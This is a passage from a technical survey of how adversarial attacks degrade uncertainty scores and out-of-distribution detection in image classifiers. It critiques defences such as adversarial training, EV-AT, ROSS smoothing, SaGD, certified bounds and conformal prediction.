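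They then trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods. On MNIST, PGD reduced the accuracy of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network from 99.26% to 0.57%, compared with 1.10% for an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained with three Bayesian methods kept 4% to 5% accuracy, as did an ordinary network. Detection of attacked images also failed, as described earlier. One of those detection results fails the second check by a small margin, because 40 extra steps aimed at the uncertainty raised the average accuracy after refusals from 24.6% to 27.3% for dropout on MNIST. The gap is close to the variation between runs, but a tester should keep the better attack for each image.

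The third task was telling ID from OOD inputs. Feng and colleagues mixed the two in equal numbers and used PGD to lower the entropy of the OOD images only. The table reports the same average accuracy as their detection test and counts every accepted OOD image as an error, so refusing inputs at random again scores about 50%, and the lowest possible score is 12.5%. Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the functions a network computes instead of over its weights.

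| ID and OOD data | Method | No attack | Noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.92 | 83.65 | 61.02 | 47.16 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.88 | 83.84 | 55.22 | 20.01 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.51 | 78.18 | 75.31 | 15.31 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Function-space variational inference | 80.54 | 80.72 | 78.15 | 15.24 |

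On CIFAR-10, a tester who tried only noise and FGSM would have concluded that the detectors were robust, but PGD made them refuse nearly all the in-distribution images before the out-of-distribution ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo held up best on MNIST but still did worse than random refusal.

The theorem is compatible with these attacks because it describes an idealised limit. Feng and colleagues explicitly accept the theorem, but their results show that the networks people can train in practice are too far from that limit to benefit. The two sets of experiments do conflict, and the corrected ones are better evidence because they identify specific errors and show what happens without them.

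The journal accepted the article a month before Feng and colleagues released their preprint, so the article does not address this criticism. Its formula for FGSM still averages the gradients of separate losses. Later work such as *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack, which targets the class first and then the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues did not repeat the ZOO experiment. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger networks trained this way is still unknown.

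## Retesting after a defence is added

A defence usually also changes the scores of ordinary inputs, so the tester first has to set a new acceptance threshold. For example, some adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks give clean images entropies spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1.8, while others give most clean images an entropy near 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would suit the second kind but reject almost every input to the first. The tester should then measure ID coverage at the new threshold and repeat the attacks on the class and on the score, in both directions, with and without gradients. Few published defences have undergone all of these tests.

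### Adversarial training and the uncertainty span

Adversarial training alters each batch of training images to fool the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It is meant to keep the predicted class stable, and its loss has no uncertainty term, but Ledda and colleagues argued in 2024 that it also protects the uncertainty score.

Their argument uses two classes, A and B. Suppose an input belongs to class A with probability z, and the network gives A the probability α. Ordinary training has the lowest expected loss at α = z. Now let an attacker reduce the probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. The expected loss becomes

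−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best α is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training therefore makes a network underconfident, so an overconfidence attack has to lower the entropy by more. An underconfidence attack should also be harder. With two classes, the entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

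The first half of this argument concerns where the entropy starts, not how far an attack can move it. The second half fails when there are many classes. With ten classes, a prediction that gives 0.5 to one class and splits the rest evenly clearly favours that class and has an entropy of 1.79, while a two-way tie, which lies on a decision boundary, has an entropy of only 0.69. An attack can therefore raise the entropy a lot without approaching a boundary. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

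They tested the claim on 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, using 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 (L∞ budget 8/255) and ImageNet (4/255). PGD pushed each prediction towards the network's original top class, then separately towards equal probabilities for all classes. The uncertainty span is the gap between the two resulting entropies. The table gives the average span for five of the CIFAR-10 networks, where the largest possible value is 2.30.

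| RobustBench entry | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli2022Efficient | 85.71% | 52.48% | 0.335 |
| Cui2023Decoupled | 92.16% | 67.73% | 0.347 |
| Peng2023Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.368 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 87.03% | 49.25% | 0.821 |
| Xu2023Exploring | 93.69% | 63.89% | 0.920 |

Robust accuracy is a poor predictor of the span. The network with the smallest span in the table has nearly the lowest accuracy under attack, and its span is small because its entropy is high on clean images. On ImageNet, the spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. All 23 networks were adversarially trained, so these figures do not show how much the training reduced the span.

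Another CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark it as unreliable. It belongs to a family known to mask its gradients, and the most damaging known attack on its predicted class is a transfer attack. The attacks Ledda and colleagues ran were adaptive in that they targeted the entropy directly, but all of them used gradients.

Ledda and colleagues also mixed the CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes and ran the overconfidence attack on those 800 only. (The caption of their results table calls it an underconfidence attack, but the AUROC falls, which fits the text's description of an overconfidence attack.) For five of the six networks, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, these five accepted 69–78% of the attacked images, compared with 51–60% of the same images before the attack. For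 Xu2023Exploring, the AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348 and the acceptance rate reached 100%. They conclude that adversarially trained models avoid the complete failure of undefended ones, but while this is true of the other five networks, it hardly describes Xu2023Exploring.

These results concern the entropy of ordinary softmax networks. For Dirichlet models, Kopetzki and colleagues found that adversarial training had only a minor effect on robustness, although they trained on attacks against the uncertainty score as well as the class. A low entropy span therefore gives no indication of whether an attack on total evidence would succeed.

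### Robust accuracy and the ranking of errors

The 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues asks something different: whether an adversarially trained network is less certain about its wrong predictions than about its right ones. AUGRC combines this ranking with the number of errors. On a large test set with error rate r, it equals

r²/2 + (1 − A) r(1 − r)

where A is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones. The first term is what a perfect ranking would give, and the second is the cost of ranking mistakes.

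The next table shows the two separately for CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation and AutoAttack at 8/255. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. EV-AT is the benchmark's own method.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUROC for errors under attack | AUGRC under attack | AUGRC, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.63% | 97.5% | 12.32% | 2.79% |
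| TRADES-AWP | 55.85% | 93.9% | 11.26% | 3.58% |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 93.2% | 11.27% | 3.48% |
| EV-AT | 55.38% | 97.0% | 10.70% | 2.20% |

Sournac and colleagues report that TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT make fewer errors than standard adversarial training, but that their uncertainty scores are worse at ranking errors above correct predictions. IKL-AT's AUGRC under attack was 11.3%, and would have been 10.2% if it had kept the AUROC of standard adversarial training, so the loss is moderate. Sournac and colleagues also write that under attack the uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions, but this does not fit their AUROCs. On CIFAR-10 with the larger of their two networks, nearly all the AUROCs under attack are above 90%, which is higher than on clean images.

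AutoAttack probably makes a classifier's confidence ranking look better than it is. When it cannot cause an error, it normally returns the original image, so correct predictions keep their usual confidence. PGD always returns a changed image, including images that are still classified correctly but are now close to a decision boundary. With Cutout augmentation, the AUGRC of standard adversarial training was 12.20% under AutoAttack and 15.54% under PGD with 100 steps, and that of IKL-AT was 12.14% and 14.06%. PGD caused fewer errors than AutoAttack overall but did more damage to selective prediction, which a test using only AutoAttack would miss.

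The two studies are compatible because a score can be stable but uninformative. A network that gave every input the same entropy would have an uncertainty span of zero and rank its errors no better than chance. IKL-AT comes from the same work as Cui2023Decoupled, which has one of the smallest spans in the earlier table, so its entropy is hard for an attack to change. Yet IKL-AT ranks errors less well than standard training does. The networks in the two studies differ, so this compares only the training methods.

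Ledda and colleagues did not measure how well the attacked scores rank errors, and Sournac and colleagues attacked only the predicted class. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, but that also targets the class. The missing test is an attack on the ranking itself, such as ACE, run on the same networks.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues' evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) tries to stabilise the whole Dirichlet distribution. It works with η_k = ln α_k, whose softmax is the predicted probability. Each training step has three parts:

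1. Compute η for the clean image, along with an evidential loss that rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises misleading evidence.
2. Use PGD to find a changed image whose η differs as much as possible from the clean one.
3. Update the weights to reduce the evidential loss plus β times that difference, with β = 20.

Logarithms put changes in evidence on a relative scale. If an attack moves no η_k by more than ρ, then S changes by a factor of at most e^ρ, and each probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, an S of 30 stays between 27.1 and 33.2, and no probability grows by more than about 22%. Training discourages large changes but does not guarantee any particular ρ.

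EV-AT had 71.84% accuracy and 6.52% AUGRC on CIFAR-10, averaged over four kinds of augmentation and over clean and attacked images. The best existing compromise, TRADES-AWP, had 70.29% and 7.68%. The gain comes more from better clean accuracy and ranking than from resisting the attack. With basic augmentation, EV-AT was slightly less accurate under attack than IKL-AT.

EV-AT does not always outperform IKL-AT. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT was more accurate under attack (30.77% versus 27.83%) and had a better (lower) average AUGRC (17.52% versus 18.02%). With Cutout, EV-AT had the better average AUGRC (16.96% versus 17.95%).

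Part of EV-AT's lead on CIFAR-10 may depend on the rejection score. When Sournac and colleagues used entropy for every method and attacked with 100-step PGD, EV-AT with Cutout still had the best average AUGRC, at 7.99% against 8.49% for TRADES-AWP. That lead of 0.50 points is smaller than the 0.84 points in the main comparison, which also used a different attack.

Removing the penalty on changes in η reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 0.96%, so evidential training alone provides almost no robustness. Replacing the attack on η in step 2 with an ordinary attack on the class slightly improved the average AUGRC, from 6.67% to 6.38%, so the benefit does not come from training against an attack on the evidence.

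EV-AT still needs only one pass per prediction. Training took 363 seconds per epoch, about the same as IKL-AT and a third less than TRADES-AWP. The 200 epochs add up to about 20 hours. The benchmark's attacks all target the class, so a tester should still run PGD on S and on the entropy, starting from both ID and OOD images.

### Median smoothing and ROSS

Median smoothing changes how the system computes the score without changing the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes the median of their scores. An attacker then has to move the scores of at least half the copies. Kopetzki and colleagues found that median smoothing significantly increased the robustness of Dirichlet models, whereas adversarial training did not.

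Median smoothing also comes with a guarantee, which Chiang and colleagues (2020) used to certify object detectors. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the input by an L2 distance ε, the new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If both quantiles are on the same side of the threshold, no attack of that size can change the decision. In practice the system estimates the quantiles from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

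Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add a second signal. Their detector, ROSS, assumes that OOD scores vary more under noise than ID scores do. It uses 25 noisy copies with σ = 0.1 and computes the median score M and the median absolute deviation D, which is the typical distance of the scores from M. Higher scores here mean more in-distribution. The final score is

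min(M, T) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ/D)

where T is the value of M that 95% of ID validation images exceed, and λ is 0.05. With T = 0.5, an input with M = 0.7 scores 1.2 if D is 0.02 but only 0.75 if D is 0.2. An input with M = 0.4 scores 0.4 whatever its D.

The formula never moves an input across T, so a system with its threshold at T makes the same decisions with ROSS as with the median alone. The stability bonus matters only at stricter thresholds and in measures such as AUROC. On clean images, its benefit is inconsistent. It raised the average CIFAR-10 AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% with GEN, a generalised entropy of the softmax output, but lowered it from 87.5% to 84.4% with the energy score.

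The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, after 40 steps of L∞ PGD. PRO is an existing detector that changes each input to lower its confidence before scoring it.

| Score | OOD attacked, 2/255 | OOD attacked, 4/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 | ID attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 56.9 | 24.1 | 3.5 | 26.0 |
| GEN with PRO | 73.0 | 41.3 | 10.5 | 56.0 |
| GEN with ROSS | 78.8 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 56.9 |

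PRO looks as good as ROSS when the attacker tries to get in-distribution images rejected, but it fails when the attacker tries to get out-of-distribution images accepted, because its own change to the input counteracts only the first kind of attack. This is a good reason to test any defence that alters the input against both kinds.

ROSS is better in both directions, but 54.3% is barely above chance, and the corresponding figure on CIFAR-100 is 43.9%. Stoica and colleagues did not report attacked results for the median alone, so it is unknown how much the stability bonus contributes to robustness. The percentile guarantee does not help at these budgets. If pixels run from 0 to 1, even a budget of 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an L2 distance of 0.43, more than four times σ. The guarantee would then depend on scores rarer than 1 in 100,000.

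The main attacks were not adaptive, because they followed the gradient of the unsmoothed score. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over the noise, with five samples and a budget of 4/255, but it left ROSS's AUROC about 3 points higher than ordinary PGD did. An adaptive attacker could start from PGD's result and never do worse, so this outcome suggests that the adaptive attack needed more samples or steps, though they take it as support for their simpler attack. They also report that black-box attacks could not reliably lower ROSS's performance within 8/255, but give no figures. Those attacks were probably weak, since ordinary PGD lowers performance a great deal within the same budget.

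More noise reduces the effect of the attack but also lowers performance without one. With σ = 0.025, the AUROC was 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% when PGD changed the OOD images by up to 8/255. With σ = 0.1, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%, and with σ = 0.25 they were 58.8% and 50.5%. The 25 copies add little time because a graphics processor handles them together. The method took 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for plain softmax confidence.

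### Training the features

A third approach is to train features that keep ID and OOD inputs apart even under attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (SaGD) maps images onto a sphere, where each class forms a tight cluster, and into a hyperbolic space, which suits data with a hierarchy of categories. The network trains on images attacked with Jitter, a variant of PGD that rescales the outputs and adds noise to the loss. The RSAM optimiser searches for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. The OOD score is the distance from an input's features to a near neighbour among the training features.

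With CIFAR-10 as ID data and six OOD datasets, SaGD's AUROC averaged 94.83% over clean images and five attacks, compared with 87.36% for ATD, the detector by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. FPR95 was 27.68% for SaGD and 42.59% for ATD. On clean images alone, SaGD's AUROC was 95.77%, only slightly below the 96.11% of the same design without Jitter or RSAM. Most of the gain comes from the adversarial training, since removing RSAM lowered the average AUROC only to 94.48%, though it raised FPR95 to 32.35%.

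The attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the iterative ones ran for 10 steps. Two of the results are warning signs. One-step FGSM did more damage than PGD, with an FPR95 of 37.19% against 28.69%. On CIFAR-100, four of the five attacks made detection slightly better, with an AUROC of 87.26% on clean images and 88.13% under PGD. An attacker who can leave the image unchanged should never do worse than no attack. This is probably because these attacks target the predicted class and not the distance score.

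The paper also reports "adaptive attacks", but these are AutoAttack and APGD, which target the class, not the detector. This is also true of AutoAttack's gradient-free component. The AUROC of 93.01% under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would withstand a direct attack. Such an attack would use PGD to move an OOD image's features closer to the nearest training features, and an ID image's features farther from them. ATD's developers attacked the detection score, so a fair comparison would run that attack on both systems.

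### Certified bounds on OOD confidence

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can succeed, which removes the need to search for one within that budget. Kopetzki and colleagues describe the method of Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) as using interval bound propagation to limit the softmax confidence everywhere within an L∞ budget of an OOD image. This technique replaces each pixel value with the interval the attacker can reach, then calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each layer in turn.

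Take a two-class network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and a budget of 0.1. The network computes

h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), g = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6), z = 2h − 3g − 1

and its confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^−z).

1. The inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3].
2. The lowest h is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. In the same way, g lies in [0, 0.3].
3. The lowest z combines the lowest h with the highest g, which gives 1 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.9. The highest is 2.2 − 0 − 1 = 1.2.
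4. Confidence is at most 77% in the first class and 71% in the second.

If the system accepts only predictions with at least 80% confidence, no change within the budget can get this input accepted. This holds for gradient attacks, noise and query searches, so adaptive attacks are unnecessary inside the certified region.

The bound is loose because step 3 combines values of h and g that cannot occur together. The highest z that any allowed input reaches is 0.9, which gives a confidence of 71%. With a threshold of 75%, the method would fail to certify a safe input. The looseness builds up over many layers, and for an ordinary deep network the bound is usually useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore include the bound in the training loss for OOD images, which trains the network to keep its intervals narrow but restricts what it can learn.

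A successor method by Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) avoids much of this drawback by using two networks. An ordinary classifier assigns probability p_k to each class k of K, while a smaller network with certified bounds estimates the probability q that the input is in-distribution. The final probability of class k is q p_k + (1 − q)/K, so confidence cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K. If the certified upper limit on q is 0.1 and there are ten classes, confidence is at most 19%, even if the classifier gives one class a probability of 1.

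A certificate covers only one image, one norm and one budget. An L∞ certificate, for example, does not cover a change that is small in L2 but large in a few pixels. Even with a bound on OOD confidence, an attacker may still be able to turn an ID image into a confident error or get good predictions refused. A limit on softmax confidence also does not limit the total evidence of a Dirichlet model. The tester should report the share of OOD test images whose certified maximum confidence is below the acceptance threshold, alongside ID coverage and accuracy, and run ordinary attacks on the remaining OOD images.

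### Conformal prediction sets

Defences for conformal prediction are meant to keep the sets of classes small under attack. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (ICML 2024) proposes uncertainty-reducing adversarial training. This method adds a term to the adversarial training loss to lower the entropy of predictions, and gives more weight to images whose true class ranks high but not first, because a little more training is most likely to shrink their sets.

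This lowers entropy, whereas Ledda and colleagues describe adversarial training as protecting a network partly by keeping entropy high. A network trained to have low entropy may be easier to push into confident errors, so a tester should rerun overconfidence attacks on it even if its prediction sets have become smaller. The original tests used standard PGD attacks on the class, which are not adapted to the conformal procedure. A query attack could use the number of classes in the prediction set as its objective, so it would need no gradients.

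Bao and colleagues use OPSA, their attack that enlarges prediction sets, during training so that the network learns to keep the sets small. OPSA is an adaptive attack on set size, but it relies on gradients. Their comparison also includes AutoAttack, whose gradient-free part tries to change the predicted class rather than enlarge the set.

Their test attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. A retest should instead fix the threshold τ on clean images, attack only the test images, and count how often the system acts on a single wrong class. A defence could reduce the average set size and still make these errors more common, because a set that shrinks from three classes to one may no longer include the correct class.
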